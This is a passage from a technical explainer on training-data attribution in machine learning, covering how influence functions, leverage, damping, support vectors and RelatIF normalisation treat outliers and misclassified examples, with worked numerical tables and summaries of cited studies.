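The two forms are equal because the p(1 − p) inside the leverage cancels the one in the second form's denominator. The second form is easy to misread, though. Since r is 1 − p, its fraction simplifies to (1 − p)/p, which on its own grows without limit as p approaches zero and suggests that a badly misclassified example could have an enormous score. Three examples with xᵢ · H⁻¹xᵢ/n fixed at 0.2 show the effect of the cancellation.

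| Probability of labelled class | Leverage | Squared residual over p(1 − p) | Self-influence divided by n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.00002 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.0095 | 19 | 0.18 |

By this measure, all three inputs are equally unusual, yet their leverages differ by a factor of up to 25, with the example on the decision boundary having the highest. SAS's manual *The LOGISTIC Procedure* therefore cautions that leverage is a poor guide to an input's distance from the others when the predicted probability is below about 0.1 or above about 0.9. Separating an input's position from its fit requires xᵢ · H⁻¹xᵢ, which still depends on the other examples' probabilities through the Hessian.

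An outlier can also have a low loss in a classifier. Fitting a logistic regression with one parameter θ and logit θx to ten examples with input 1, seven labelled positive and three negative, gives θ = 0.85. An eleventh example with input 10 should be positive but is labelled negative. The model fitted without it gives that label a probability of 0.0002. Adding the example to the training set lowers θ to −0.12 and raises the probability of the wrong label to 0.77. The mislabelled example then has a residual of 0.23, compared with about 0.5 for the correctly labelled examples, and the lowest loss in the dataset. Its self-influence is still about 19 times that of any other example.

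### When influence functions understate an outlier

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing an example using the Hessian of the full training set, which still includes the curvature that example contributed. If the example supplied most of the curvature in some direction, removing it will move the model's parameters much further in that direction than the estimate predicts.

The Newton step corrects for this by subtracting the example's contribution from the Hessian and then jumping to the minimum of the quadratic that matches the slope and curvature of the remaining loss. When one example is removed from a linear regression, this gives the classical correction, which divides the estimate by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage. The same division applies in logistic regression. It increases the estimate by about 1% at a leverage of 0.01, doubles it at 0.5, and multiplies it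 by ten at 0.9.

| Model | Leverage of the outlier | True shift in the parameter | Influence function | Newton step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ten points | 0.90 | −1 | −0.1 | −1 |
| Logistic, eleven examples | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.11 | 0.92 |

The Newton step is exact for linear regression, where the loss is quadratic, and slightly underestimates the change for logistic regression. According to the tutorial for statsmodels, a Python statistics library, one-step estimates are usually accurate for small changes and too small for large ones.

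The effect of removing an example on its own loss is harder to estimate. In the linear case, half the squared error for the bad record rises from 0.5 to 50 when the model no longer trains on it, an increase of 49.5. The influence function predicts an increase of 0.9. The Newton estimate that Dorseuil and colleagues use predicts 9, even though its parameter shift is exact. Both estimates are too low because they multiply the shift by the current slope of the example's loss, which steepens as the model moves away. Dorseuil and colleagues prove that as leverage h approaches 1 in linear regression, the influence function recovers only a fraction 2(1 − h)² of the true increase and the Newton estimate 2(1 − h). It is better to recompute the loss when the exact shift is known.

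Ordinary examples have much lower leverage than these. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, worked out how the errors grow in a logistic regression whose d input features follow a normal distribution, when k of its n training examples are removed. For a random choice of examples, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the typical error in the parameters scales as

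- kd/n² for the Newton step; and
- (k^{3/2}d^{1/2} + k^{1/2}d^{3/2})/n² for the gap between the Newton step and the influence function.

Removing one example shifts the parameters by roughly √d/n. The influence function leaves out a share of that shift equal to the example's leverage, which averages d/n, so the gap is about d^{3/2}/n². This is larger than the Newton error for a single example by a factor of about √d, or 20 with 400 features.

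Earlier proofs assumed that the loss curves strongly everywhere, which often isn't true even of simple models. Rubinstein and Hopkins assume this only near the Newton step. Their scaling results still assume that k and d are much smaller than √n, so an average example's leverage is tiny and both estimates are accurate. Normally distributed inputs also contain no extreme outliers. For a single outlier, the factor 1 − h is a better guide to the error than these averages.

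The Newton step is rarely used at scale because it requires a different inverse Hessian for each set of removed examples, while influence functions can use the same one for every set. The exception is removing a single example from a linear layer, which requires only the example's leverage.

Dorseuil and colleagues used this to test whether leverage adds any information beyond the loss in deep networks. They studied membership inference, an attack that tries to tell whether a given example was in a model's training data. They trained 200 networks on random halves of each dataset to find the examples most exposed to the attack. Then they computed scores from a single network's last layer and checked how many of the most exposed 1% appeared among the top-scoring 5%.

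| Dataset and model | Loss | Gradient length | Influence function | Newton step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 53.7% | 36.8% | 62.2% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 23.5% | 12.3% | 35.2% | 36.8% |
| California house prices, deep network | 52.2% | 22.5% | 75.5% | 74.9% |
| Movie reviews, linear layer on a frozen BERT | 10.7% | 7.2% | 8.9% | 8.2% |

The scores with leverage beat the loss in seven of eight settings. The exception was the movie-review model, whose training loss had barely fallen. The Newton correction made little difference, which is expected if few examples had a leverage near 1. The attack is a suitable test because it exploits the difference between an example's loss with and without training on it, which is what self-influence estimates. In the two settings where Dorseuil and colleagues also computed influence over the whole network,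 the whole-network version found fewer of the exposed examples than the last-layer version did.

### Flat directions and damping

The inverse Hessian treats each direction separately. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in parameter space, and the eigenvalue λₖ measures the curvature along direction eₖ. An input's squared length under the inverse Hessian is

x · H⁻¹x = Σₖ (x · eₖ)²/λₖ

Flat directions, where λₖ is small, therefore get the most weight. In linear regression, these are the directions along which the training inputs vary little, and beam 4's leverage comes from one of them.

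In deep networks, curvature can differ extremely between directions. Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, examined a ResNet-18 image classifier with only its last layer trained on CIFAR-10. Their method replaces the Hessian with a matrix that records how much the examples' output gradients vary in each direction. The largest eigenvalue of this matrix was 271,000 times the smallest. A small disturbance along the flattest direction can therefore change a score more than a large one elsewhere, and may have little to do with what the model learned. Li and colleagues use "self-influence" to mean only the leverage-like length, without the residual, so their values are not comparable with the self-influence above.

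Damping limits the amplification by adding a constant δ to every eigenvalue, which turns 1/λ into 1/(λ + δ). Directions with eigenvalues much larger than δ are barely affected, and no direction's weight can exceed 1/δ. Damping can change which outlier ranks first. Suppose training examples A and B have equal residuals. A has a component of 1 along a direction with eigenvalue 0.01, and B has a component of 5 along a direction with eigenvalue 1.

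| Damping | Squared length of A | Squared length of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 25 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 24.8 |
| 0.1 | 9.1 | 22.7 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 12.5 |

Any damping above about 0.03 puts B first. With very heavy damping, the inverse Hessian becomes a multiple of the identity matrix, and the influence function ranks examples the same way as the plain product of gradients. Damping therefore demotes inputs that are unusual in flat directions, but it does not correct for large residuals or large gradients.

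No single damping value is always correct. If training included a penalty on the squared size of the parameters, the penalty adds a constant to the Hessian and belongs in the estimate. *TICDA* (Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues, 2026) fits a linear model with such a penalty to the internal features of a network for tabular data, where self-influence is again the squared residual times leverage. It fixes the penalty at 10 for all 38 datasets. Some damping can be realistic even without a penalty. Gradient descent with step size η needs on the order of 1/(ηλ) steps to settle along a direction with curvature λ, so in a finite training run the model may never make the large movements that an undamped formula predicts. And when a network has more parameters than training examples, a linear approximation without damping can give every example a leverage of 1, so leverage can't distinguish between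 them.

### Input outliers and boundary points in deep networks

Outliers also shape the curvature itself. Gradient descent is stable along a direction only while the curvature there is below 2/η. In many networks, the largest curvature rises during training until it hovers around this limit, which is called the edge of stability. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, asked which training examples benefit from training at the edge of stability.

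They trained a small network to tell cars from trucks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and followed four groups of 50 images each: typical images near the average of their class, boundary images whose nearest neighbours had mixed labels, input outliers, and typical images with flipped labels. To make the input outliers, they pushed typical images away from the opposite class by three times the difference between the class averages. When the network reached the edge of stability, they split the run in two. One branch kept the same step size. The other halved it, which raised the curvature limit and moved the network away from the edge.

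With a squared-error loss, the network learned the input outliers and mislabelled images faster at the edge, while the typical and boundary images did better away from it. As the network reached the edge, the input outliers' gradient pointed almost exactly along the steepest direction. The boundary images' gradient was mostly perpendicular to that direction, but the steepest direction turned towards the boundary images once the network had fitted the outliers.

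This advantage depended on the outliers' direction as well as their distance. When Kwag and colleagues pushed each outlier equally far in a random direction, the group's pull along the steepest direction fell by a factor of about ten and most of the advantage disappeared. The advantage also depended on the loss. With cross-entropy, the input outliers still pointed along the steepest direction, but the network soon classified them confidently and their gradients shrank. Only the mislabelled images, whose residuals stayed large, kept the advantage.

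Whether outliers or boundary points benefit more also depends on the data. For cats and dogs, the boundary images were farther from their class averages than the artificial outliers and benefited most until the researchers moved the outliers farther out. In a ResNet, the mislabelled images benefited most. In a test with small ImageNet pictures, the input outliers gained from the edge with two or three classes, but no group gained with five or ten.

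These experiments measured learning speed, not attribution scores, which can behave differently when they use an inverse Hessian. An inverse Hessian shrinks steep directions the most, so a group of similar outliers can lower the score of each member by creating a steep direction. If the ten-point regression had ten copies of the bad record instead of one, each copy's leverage would drop from 0.9 to 0.1 and its residual from 1 to 0.11, because the other nine copies would keep the fitted line near the same point. Every bad record would then have a lower self-influence than every correct one. A score without an inverse Hessian, such as TracIn, doesn't shrink steep directions, but the small residuals would still keep the bad records' scores low at the final checkpoint.

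## Where influential points lie relative to the decision boundary

The solution of a support vector machine (SVM) depends only on training examples that are close to the decision boundary or on the wrong side of it. All other examples have a weight of exactly zero, whereas in most classifiers every example has at least a small effect on the fit. Classifiers trained on logistic or cross-entropy loss behave similarly to SVMs, but the weight of examples on the correct side shrinks gradually with distance from the boundary and never reaches zero.

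### Support vectors

The hard-margin SVM is meant for data that a linear boundary can separate without error. With parameters θ, an intercept b and labels y of +1 or −1, it minimises

½‖θ‖², subject to yᵢ(θ · xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every training example i

The left side of the constraint is the margin. Dividing it by the length of θ gives the geometric distance to the boundary, so the shortest θ that satisfies the constraints puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The theory of constrained optimisation gives the solution the form

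θ = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, where αᵢ ≥ 0, and αᵢ = 0 whenever the margin of i exceeds 1

The examples with positive weights αᵢ are the support vectors.

If a support vector machine is trained on six examples on a line, with negative labels at −6, −4 and −3 and positive labels at 3, 5 and 8, its boundary is at 0, halfway between −3 and 3. Those two examples are the support vectors. They have a weight of 1/18 each, and the other four have a weight of zero. Removing the example at 8 changes nothing, so its leave-one-out effect is zero for every prediction. Removing the example at 3 moves the boundary to 1. Lecture slides from the University of Washington describe support vectors as the most "confusable" points, whose movement shifts the boundary.

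The weight αᵢ is also the rate at which ½‖θ‖² rises as the margin required of example i rises. Yeh and colleagues similarly interpret the weight in their representer values as an example's resistance to shrinking the last layer.

Real data is often not separable, so the soft-margin SVM allows margins below 1 with a penalty of C per unit of shortfall. An example has a weight of 0 if its margin is above 1, C if its margin is below 1, and between 0 and C if its margin is exactly 1. A badly misclassified example therefore has the same weight as a correctly classified one just inside the margin. With logistic loss, the weight is the residual, which falls smoothly as the margin increases instead of dropping from C to 0 at a margin of 1.

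### One outlier in a hard-margin classifier

A hard margin puts no cap on the weights. Adding a positive example at −2 to the six examples moves the boundary to −2.5. The examples at −3 and −2 then have a weight of 2 each, 36 times the old value, and the three original positive examples have zero weight.

Nakayama (2026), in *Outliers and the Hard-Margin Linear SVM in High-Dimension, Low-Sample-Size Settings*, works out when this happens in data with far more dimensions than examples, such as genetic microarrays. In the basic case, all the outliers are labelled class 2. Each is displaced from the midpoint between the two class means in a direction unrelated to the difference between the classes. Its effective squared distance D is the squared distance of its mean from the midpoint plus its total variance. Several outliers act together through

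κ = 1/(1/D₁ + 1/D₂ + … + 1/Dₘ)

so m equally distant outliers have the same effect as a single one with D/m. Let Δ be the squared distance between the class means. When κ falls below Δ/4, the squared distance from the midpoint to class 2's own mean, every ordinary class-2 example loses its weight in the high-dimensional limit.

Nakayama tested this in 20,000 dimensions, with ten ordinary examples per class and outliers at D = 2Δ. For these settings, the formula gives a threshold of eight outliers. In rescaled units, the total weight of the ordinary class-2 examples was 2.37 with one outlier, 0.04 with eight and zero with ten.

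An outlier labelled class 2 can also ruin the predictions for class 1. In another simulation, with Δ = 3,000, Nakayama added one outlier to the 20 ordinary examples, then repeated the test with a second, equally distant outlier labelled class 1.

| Effective squared distance of each outlier | Error on new class-1 examples, one outlier | Error on new class-1 examples, one outlier in each class |
|---|---|---|
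| 210 | 100% | 0% |
| 700 | 100% | 0% |
| 1,050 | 97% | 0% |
| 1,330 | 53% | 0% |
| 1,750 | 2% | 0% |
| 2,800 | 0% | 0% |

Here Δ/4 is 750, so at 1,050 the ordinary class-2 examples still have some weight, yet the classifier gets almost every new class-1 example wrong. The outlier must score at least 1, but it lies near the midpoint, so changing θ has little effect on its score. The intercept rises instead, which causes the errors by raising the scores of all new examples, including those from class 1. The classifier still fits all 21 training examples perfectly, because the hard margin requires it.

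The harmful outliers in the table are not far from the rest of the data. With 20,000 dimensions of random noise, an ordinary example has a squared distance of about 20,750 from the midpoint, so an outlier with a squared distance of 700 is unusually close to it. Distant outliers are nearly harmless, because a tiny weight on a long vector is enough to produce the required margin. In a simulation where κ was about 42 times Δ, the outlier had less than 2% of its class's total weight.

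A large weight doesn't always mean a large effect on predictions, either. With one outlier in each class at a squared distance of 210, Nakayama's formulas give the two outliers about 94% of the total weight, but the predictions are the same as on clean data because the outliers' effects on the intercept cancel. Removing both would change almost nothing, but removing only one would ruin the predictions for the class it is labelled with, because nothing would offset the other outlier's effect.

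This case is also difficult for methods that split a prediction into similarity terms, such as representer points. When features are measured from the midpoint, a central outlier has almost no similarity to a new class-1 example, so its term αᵢyᵢ(xᵢ · xₜ) is close to zero. The outlier affects the prediction through the intercept, which the sum omits unless the method treats the intercept as an extra feature.

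Nakayama's analysis does not cover every kind of bad example. An ordinary example with a flipped label differs from the midpoint mainly in its noise and along the line between the class means. The assumptions also exclude outliers displaced along that line when the class difference is large. Nakayama expects that a soft margin, which caps each weight, or a correction to the intercept would limit the damage.

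### Logistic loss on separable data

Logistic regression gives every example some weight. At a large positive margin m, the residual 1/(1 + eᵐ) is close to e⁻ᵐ, so it shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 for each extra unit of margin. It is 0.0067 at a margin of 5 and 0.000045 at a margin of 10. Far on the wrong side of the boundary, the residual is close to 1.

If the data is separable, the weights become more unequal the longer training continues. Once a boundary separates the classes, multiplying all the parameters by a constant greater than 1 enlarges every margin and lowers the loss. The loss therefore has no finite minimum, and the parameters grow without limit. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that under gradient descent with a small enough fixed step size, the parameters after t steps are

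θ(t) = θ̂ log t + ρ(t)

where θ̂ is the hard-margin SVM solution for a model without a separate intercept. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets, so the direction of θ(t) approaches the direction of θ̂. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. As the parameters grow, all the margins become large, and each residual approaches e⁻ᵐ.
2. Doubling the parameters doubles every margin, which squares the ratio between any two residuals. Eventually only the examples with the smallest margins contribute noticeably to the gradient.
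3. Each further step then adds a positively weighted combination of those examples to the parameters. Because the parameters grow without limit, these additions eventually outweigh everything that came before.
4. The limiting direction is therefore a positively weighted combination of its own smallest-margin examples. These are exactly the conditions for an SVM solution, and those examples are the support vectors.

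The formula also shows how much the choice of checkpoint matters. Ignoring constants, the residual of a support vector falls like 1/t, and that of an example with twice the margin falls like 1/t². After 10,000 steps, the support vector has 10,000 times the weight of the other example at the final checkpoint. If we sum the residuals over all 10,000 steps, as TracIn does in its ideal form, the totals are about 9.8 and 1.6, a ratio of only about six. Scores from the end of training can therefore be almost as sparse as SVM weights even though other examples also contributed substantially to the parameters.

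Convergence to the SVM direction is slow. Soudry and colleagues show that the loss falls in proportion to 1/t, while for almost all datasets the gap in direction falls only in proportion to 1/log t. Halving that gap therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to a million. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 theory of deep learning, describes late training as mostly lengthening the parameter vector and only slowly rotating it.

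The result depends on how the model trains. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) describes how logistic regression on separable data also approaches this boundary as a penalty on the squared size of the parameters shrinks to zero. A penalty of fixed size generally leads to a different boundary, and so does the Adam optimiser. Soudry and colleagues extend their theorem to several classes, but for deep networks they cover only the training of a single layer in a restricted setting. Influence functions need a penalty here because they assume the loss has a minimum, and unpenalised logistic loss has none on separable data.

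A model trained to zero training error fits every training label, including the wrong ones. A memorised mislabelled example usually has neighbours from the other class, so the decision boundary has to pass close to it. The example is therefore likely to be a support vector, and it can have a high influence score even though its loss is small in absolute terms.

### Sparse attribution with DualXDA

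Yolcu et al. (2025), in *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA*, use SVM theory to make attribution faster and to attribute predictions to fewer training examples. They observe that existing methods give non-negligible scores to many training examples, which makes it hard to see which ones were decisive. An SVM's score is a sum over its support vectors alone, so most training examples contribute nothing, without the user having to choose a cut-off.

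The framework uses DualDA to compute sparse attribution scores and XDA to explain why a training example is relevant to a test example. XDA identifies the input features that matter, using existing techniques for explaining predictions by their features. Yolcu et al. report that DualDA achieved high attribution quality and performed well on several practical tasks. It produced explanations up to 4.1 million times faster than the original influence functions and up to 11,000 times faster than their most efficient approximation.

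Sparsity does not remove outlier bias. An SVM drops the examples it classifies correctly beyond the margin, which are often the most typical of their class, and keeps those near the boundary or on the wrong side. A soft margin partly limits the bias by capping each example's weight at C. A badly misclassified example therefore can't outweigh one just inside the margin, and their ranking depends on their similarity to the test example.

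### Influence when the dimension matches the sample size

*Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (Cui, 2026) derives how influence varies with distance from the boundary when a linear model has about as many parameters as training examples. In the classical setting, with few parameters and a very large sample, an example's influence depends only on that example. When the two numbers are comparable, its influence also depends on all the other examples.

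The inputs follow a normal distribution with the same variance in every direction. A fixed true vector β determines each label, which for classification is the sign of β · x. The model minimises the average loss plus a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖². Cui measures the influence of example i as

influence(i) = n‖θ − θ₍ᵢ₎‖²

where θ₍ᵢ₎ are the parameters after removing example i and refitting. This is a global measure, because it records how far the parameters move and not what happens to any one prediction.

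Removing an example shifts the parameters by approximately its residual times H₍ᵢ₎⁻¹xᵢ/n, where H₍ᵢ₎ is the Hessian without that example. In so many dimensions, random inputs all have nearly the same length under the inverse Hessian. The influence therefore simplifies to

influence(i) ≈ V₂rᵢ²

with the same constant V₂ for every example. The set-up thus removes almost all variation in leverage, and the residual alone determines the ranking.

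The residual depends on the margin the example would have if the model had trained without it. Including the example raises that margin by V₁rᵢ, where V₁ is another shared constant. Leverage measures this same pull towards an example's own label in linear regression.

Cui proves that as the sample size and dimension grow in a fixed ratio, the distribution of influence across training examples approaches one that these formulas determine. In a simulation of logistic regression with 8,000 examples in 4,000 dimensions, the predicted and actual distributions matched closely. Most examples had low to moderate influence, and the number of examples dropped quickly at higher levels of influence.

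Cui finds that mean influence falls as distance from the decision boundary grows. But at any given distance, the distribution of influence has two peaks, a large one at low values and a small one at high values, and these move further apart as the distance grows.

The two peaks arise because Cui's "margin" is the logit θ₍ᵢ₎ · xᵢ, without the label. It measures how far an example lies from the boundary and on which side, but not whether the model classifies it correctly. Many examples with a logit of 2 have a positive label, and so a margin of 2 in the usual sense, but a few have a negative label and a margin of −2. The correctly classified examples form the low peak and the misclassified ones form the high peak.

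The table below works this out with both constants set to 1 and a plausible share of misclassified examples at each distance.

| Size of logit without the example | Influence if correctly classified | Influence if misclassified | Share misclassified | Mean influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 50% | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.60 | 10% | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.0003 | 0.91 | 0.5% | 0.005 |

Misclassified examples have more influence the farther they are from the decision boundary. Mean influence across all examples still falls with distance, because misclassified examples become rarer and correctly classified ones lose almost all their influence.

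This explanation assumes noiseless labels, as does Cui's main theorem, and the extension to noisy labels is a conjecture. If random errors flipped a fixed share of the labels at every distance, misclassified examples would still occur far from the boundary, and the mean would level off near that share times V₂. With the constants in the table, flipping more than about 16% of the labels would make distant examples more influential on average than those on the boundary.

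The theorem also covers only the overall distribution of influence. Cui uses a heuristic argument to get from the theorem to the results for a given distance from the decision boundary, and also reports simulations in 3,000 dimensions.

### Checks on digits and chest X-rays

To see whether the pattern holds outside normally distributed data, Cui used two image tasks: telling odd from even MNIST digits and diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays. Each experiment had four steps.

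1. Train a three-layer network on 3,000 digits or 1,000 X-rays, and keep its internal features.
2. Fit a logistic regression to the features of a large separate set, 50,000 digits or 3,000 X-rays, and treat its parameters as the true vector β.
3. Fit a second logistic regression to only 500 examples, which gives a less accurate boundary.
4. Create an artificial feature vector, label it according to β, add it to the 500 examples, and measure the change in the error on separate test images.

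Repeating the last step across the plane that contains both parameter vectors produced a map of influence. It looked similar to the map for normally distributed data, where influence is highest in the region that the model misclassifies.

The resemblance is only qualitative. The experiment adds examples instead of removing them, and it measures test error instead of movement in the parameters. The added points are feature vectors that need not correspond to any real image. Their labels always agree with β, so a misclassified point is an error in the model, not in the label. Adding such a point can correct the boundary, whereas a mislabelled example in the same place would push it the wrong way. Because ‖θ − θ₍ᵢ₎‖² measures only the size of the parameter change, it doesn't distinguish these cases.

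Cui restricts the conclusions to linear models and cites evidence that leave-one-out effects are much less stable in neural networks.

### Close to the boundary or on the wrong side

Among correctly classified examples, those nearest the decision boundary have the most influence. Misclassified examples have even more, and their influence grows with their distance from the boundary. Both patterns follow from the residual, which falls steadily as the signed margin rises from large negative to large positive values. They hold exactly only when other factors, such as leverage, are equal.

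Influence is highest near the boundary when it is averaged over labels. This average is useful in active learning, where a researcher must choose which unlabelled examples to label. Without the labels, the researcher cannot tell which distant examples the model gets wrong, and most distant examples will turn out to be correctly classified and uninformative. Choosing examples near the boundary is therefore a sensible rule, and Cui presents the result as support for it.

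In training-data attribution, the labels are known, so the signed margin is the relevant quantity. A misclassified example far from the decision boundary belongs near the top of the ranking, however rare such examples are. In the table above, a misclassified example with a logit of 4 has about 2,900 times the influence of a correctly classified example with the same logit.

The examples that rank highest therefore depend on how closely the model fits its training data. If the model still misclassifies some training examples, as the surname network did, those are likely to rank first. If it fits every label, the examples with the smallest positive margins tend to score highest at the end of training. These can include ambiguous inputs, rare inputs and examples whose wrong labels the model has memorised.

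## Why the same examples explain many predictions, and what normalising changes

An influence score depends on how far a training example would move the model's parameters and on how well that movement lines up with the test example. The distance is the same for every test example. A misclassified or unusual training example moves the parameters a long way, so it is more likely to score highly on any prediction. Barshan and colleagues call this effect global influence, and their correction, RelatIF (short for relative influence), divides it out.

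### Projection and cosine similarity

Extra weight on training example i moves the parameters by −H⁻¹gᵢ per unit of weight, and the loss on test example t falls fastest in the direction −gₜ. The influence is the dot product of these two vectors:

influence(i, t) = ‖gₜ‖ × ‖H⁻¹gᵢ‖ × cos φ

where φ is the angle between them. The length of the test gradient doesn't affect the ranking. What remains is the length of the parameter movement times the cosine, which is the length of its projection onto the test direction. A long vector can have a long projection even when it points in quite a different direction.

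Suppose a model has two parameters and 73 training examples. Seventy-two are typical, and each moves the parameters by one unit, in directions spaced 5 degrees apart around a full circle. The other is an outlier that moves them by ten units, in a direction halfway between two of the typical ones. Every test example has a typical training example within 2.5 degrees of its direction. But if examples are ranked by dot product, the outlier scores higher whenever its cosine with the test direction is above about 0.1, or at any angle up to 84 degrees. It therefore ranks first for 47% of all possible test directions. Ranking by cosine alone reduces this to 0.7%.

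Barshan and colleagues illustrate the same effect with a linear classifier for points on a plane. One outlier is the most influential training example for every test point in a large region, and five other high-loss examples are the most influential for points elsewhere. When they rank by RelatIF, the outlier's region shrinks and 65 other examples are the most influential across the rest of the plane.

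### Deriving the two RelatIF scores

RelatIF selects the training example whose change in weight can alter the test loss the most while altering the model by only a limited amount. The result depends on how one measures the change in the model, and Barshan and colleagues work out two versions.

The θ-RelatIF score limits the distance that the parameters move to at most δ.

1. Extra weight ε on example i moves the parameters by −εH⁻¹gᵢ and changes the test loss by −ε × influence(i, t).
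2. The budget therefore requires |ε| ≤ δ/‖H⁻¹gᵢ‖.
3. The change in the test loss is proportional to ε, so it is largest when ε is at its limit. Its size there is δ × |influence(i, t)|/‖H⁻¹gᵢ‖.
4. The budget δ is the same for every training example, so it can be dropped from the ranking.

This leaves

θ-RelatIF(i, t) = influence(i, t)/‖H⁻¹gᵢ‖

which equals ‖gₜ‖ cos φ. For a given test example, the ranking is by cosine.

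The ℓ-RelatIF score instead limits the average squared change in the model's loss over the training inputs, with labels drawn from the model's own predicted probabilities. Here the Fisher information matrix F, the average of g gᵀ over those inputs and labels, replaces the Hessian. F roughly equals the Hessian when the model's probabilities match the data.

1. Extra weight ε on example i changes the loss on an example z by −ε g_z · F⁻¹gᵢ.
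2. The average of the square of this is ε² gᵢ · F⁻¹(average of g_z g_zᵀ)F⁻¹gᵢ. The matrix in the brackets is F itself, so it cancels one of the inverses and leaves ε² gᵢ · F⁻¹gᵢ.
3. That is ε² times the self-influence of i, so the budget requires |ε| ≤ δ/√self-influence(i).

The same reasoning as before then gives

ℓ-RelatIF(i, t) = influence(i, t)/√self-influence(i)

This is also a cosine, but in a space that the inverse Fisher matrix stretches along the flat directions. Unlike the first budget, the second doesn't depend on the parameters' units.

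Both derivations treat the first-order estimates as exact. RelatIF therefore inherits whatever errors the underlying influence function makes.

### What cancels and what remains

In a model with a single output, the residual is a factor of the training gradient, so it appears in both the influence and the divisor and cancels. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) describes this cancellation for ℓ-RelatIF. The label still decides whether the score is positive or negative, but how badly the model fits the example no longer affects the score's size. A misclassified point with a residual of 0.95 loses its 95-fold advantage over a confidently fitted point with a residual of 0.01.

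The cancellation also changes what the score measures. Deleting an example always removes the same amount of weight. RelatIF instead gives each example as much extra weight as the budget allows, so if two inputs are equally unusual, the confidently fitted point receives 95 times as much as the misclassified one. A high RelatIF score means that an example pushes the model in the right direction for this prediction, but removing the example may have little effect.

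With several classes, the output gradient has one entry per class. Normalising removes the gradient's length but keeps the proportions between its entries. If the model gives a training image's labelled class a probability of 0.999999, the image's normalised score still depends on how the remaining millionth is divided among the wrong classes. That division is normally unimportant, but after normalising it affects the score as much as the same proportions would for a badly misclassified image.

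The divisor in ℓ-RelatIF also depends on how unusual the input is, since self-influence grows with the input's squared length under the inverse Hessian. Dividing by it therefore also removes the advantage of an input far from the others. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* makes the opposite choice. Its score measures how much more uncertain the model would become about the test prediction if it lost a training example. This score also ignores the residual, but for a given connection to the test example, it ranks an unusual input higher because no other example supplies the same information.

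Normalising can't help an example whose gradient is exactly zero, because a zero vector has no direction. In a support vector machine, every example beyond the margin has a zero gradient. Barshan and colleagues show that the influence function and ℓ-RelatIF therefore rank only the support vectors. The influence function ranks them by their similarity to the test example, and ℓ-RelatIF divides that similarity by the length of the training example's feature vector.

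RelatIF also takes more computation. An ordinary influence function requires calculating H⁻¹gₜ only once for a test example, then taking its dot product with every training gradient. RelatIF's divisor requires a separate calculation with the inverse Hessian for each training example. Barshan and colleagues made this feasible for larger models by approximating the Hessian in blocks and computing all the divisors in advance.

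### Results on digits and photographs

Barshan and colleagues measured the repetition on a logistic regression for MNIST digits with 92% test accuracy and a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10 with 73% accuracy and 24,234 parameters. For each of 10,000 test images, they listed the training images with the highest positive scores. They counted the distinct training images across all the lists and averaged the probabilities the model gave to those images' labels.

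| Model and score | Distinct images ranked first | Their mean probability | Distinct images in the top five | Their mean probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, influence function | 2,704 | 0.168 | 4,984 | 0.268 |
| MNIST, θ-RelatIF | 8,582 | 0.929 | 29,317 | 0.922 |
| MNIST, ℓ-RelatIF | 8,776 | 0.938 | 30,431 | 0.930 |
| CIFAR-10, influence function | 2,279 | 0.431 | 4,869 | 0.511 |
| CIFAR-10, θ-RelatIF | 8,264 | 0.918 | 26,381 | 0.910 |
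| CIFAR-10, ℓ-RelatIF | 8,336 | 0.931 | 26,550 | 0.920 |

The top-five lists have 50,000 places in total. On MNIST, each image that the influence function selected fills ten of those places on average, compared with 1.7 for θ-RelatIF. The images at the top of the influence rankings have a mean probability of 0.168, so the logistic regression gets most of them wrong. That mean counts each distinct image once, however many lists it appears in, so it doesn't show whether the most repeated images are also the worst fitted.

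Most training images are well fitted, so a ranking that doesn't depend on the residual will mostly return well-fitted images. A high mean probability under RelatIF therefore doesn't show that RelatIF favours them.

Barshan and colleagues tested the effect of the top-ranked training images using 100 randomly chosen MNIST test images. For each test image, they removed the highest-scoring training image, retrained the logistic regression with the same random seed, and recorded the changes. They included the nearest neighbour in pixel space for comparison.

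| Removed image | Rise in test loss | Movement of the parameters | Change in training losses (root sum of squares) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.0106 ± 0.0023 | 0.039 ± 0.003 | 0.879 ± 0.092 |
| θ-RelatIF | 0.0084 ± 0.0027 | 0.004 ± 0.001 | 0.080 ± 0.033 |
| ℓ-RelatIF | 0.0086 ± 0.0028 | 0.004 ± 0.002 | 0.068 ± 0.036 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 ± 0.0025 | 0.003 ± 0.001 | 0.044 ± 0.024 |

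The ± values are standard errors. The rise in test loss is similar for the influence function and RelatIF, and the ranges overlap, so the experiment doesn't establish that either picks images with a larger effect on the prediction. RelatIF's images have about a tenth of the global effect, meaning they change the rest of the model much less, and this difference is far larger than the standard errors.

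The comparison with the nearest neighbour is less clear. Its mean effect on the test loss is a little over half that of RelatIF's images, but those ranges overlap too. The rankings do differ. On CIFAR-10, 2.6% to 5.6% of the images that RelatIF returned were also among the test image's nearest neighbours. On MNIST the overlap was 26% to 35%, compared with at most 2.7% for the influence function. The nearest neighbours of a CIFAR-10 photograph often had similar colours but showed something else. RelatIF could return more meaningful matches. For example, for a red truck that the network mistook for a car, it returned red cars of a similar shade and shape.

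### Cosine similarity without the Hessian

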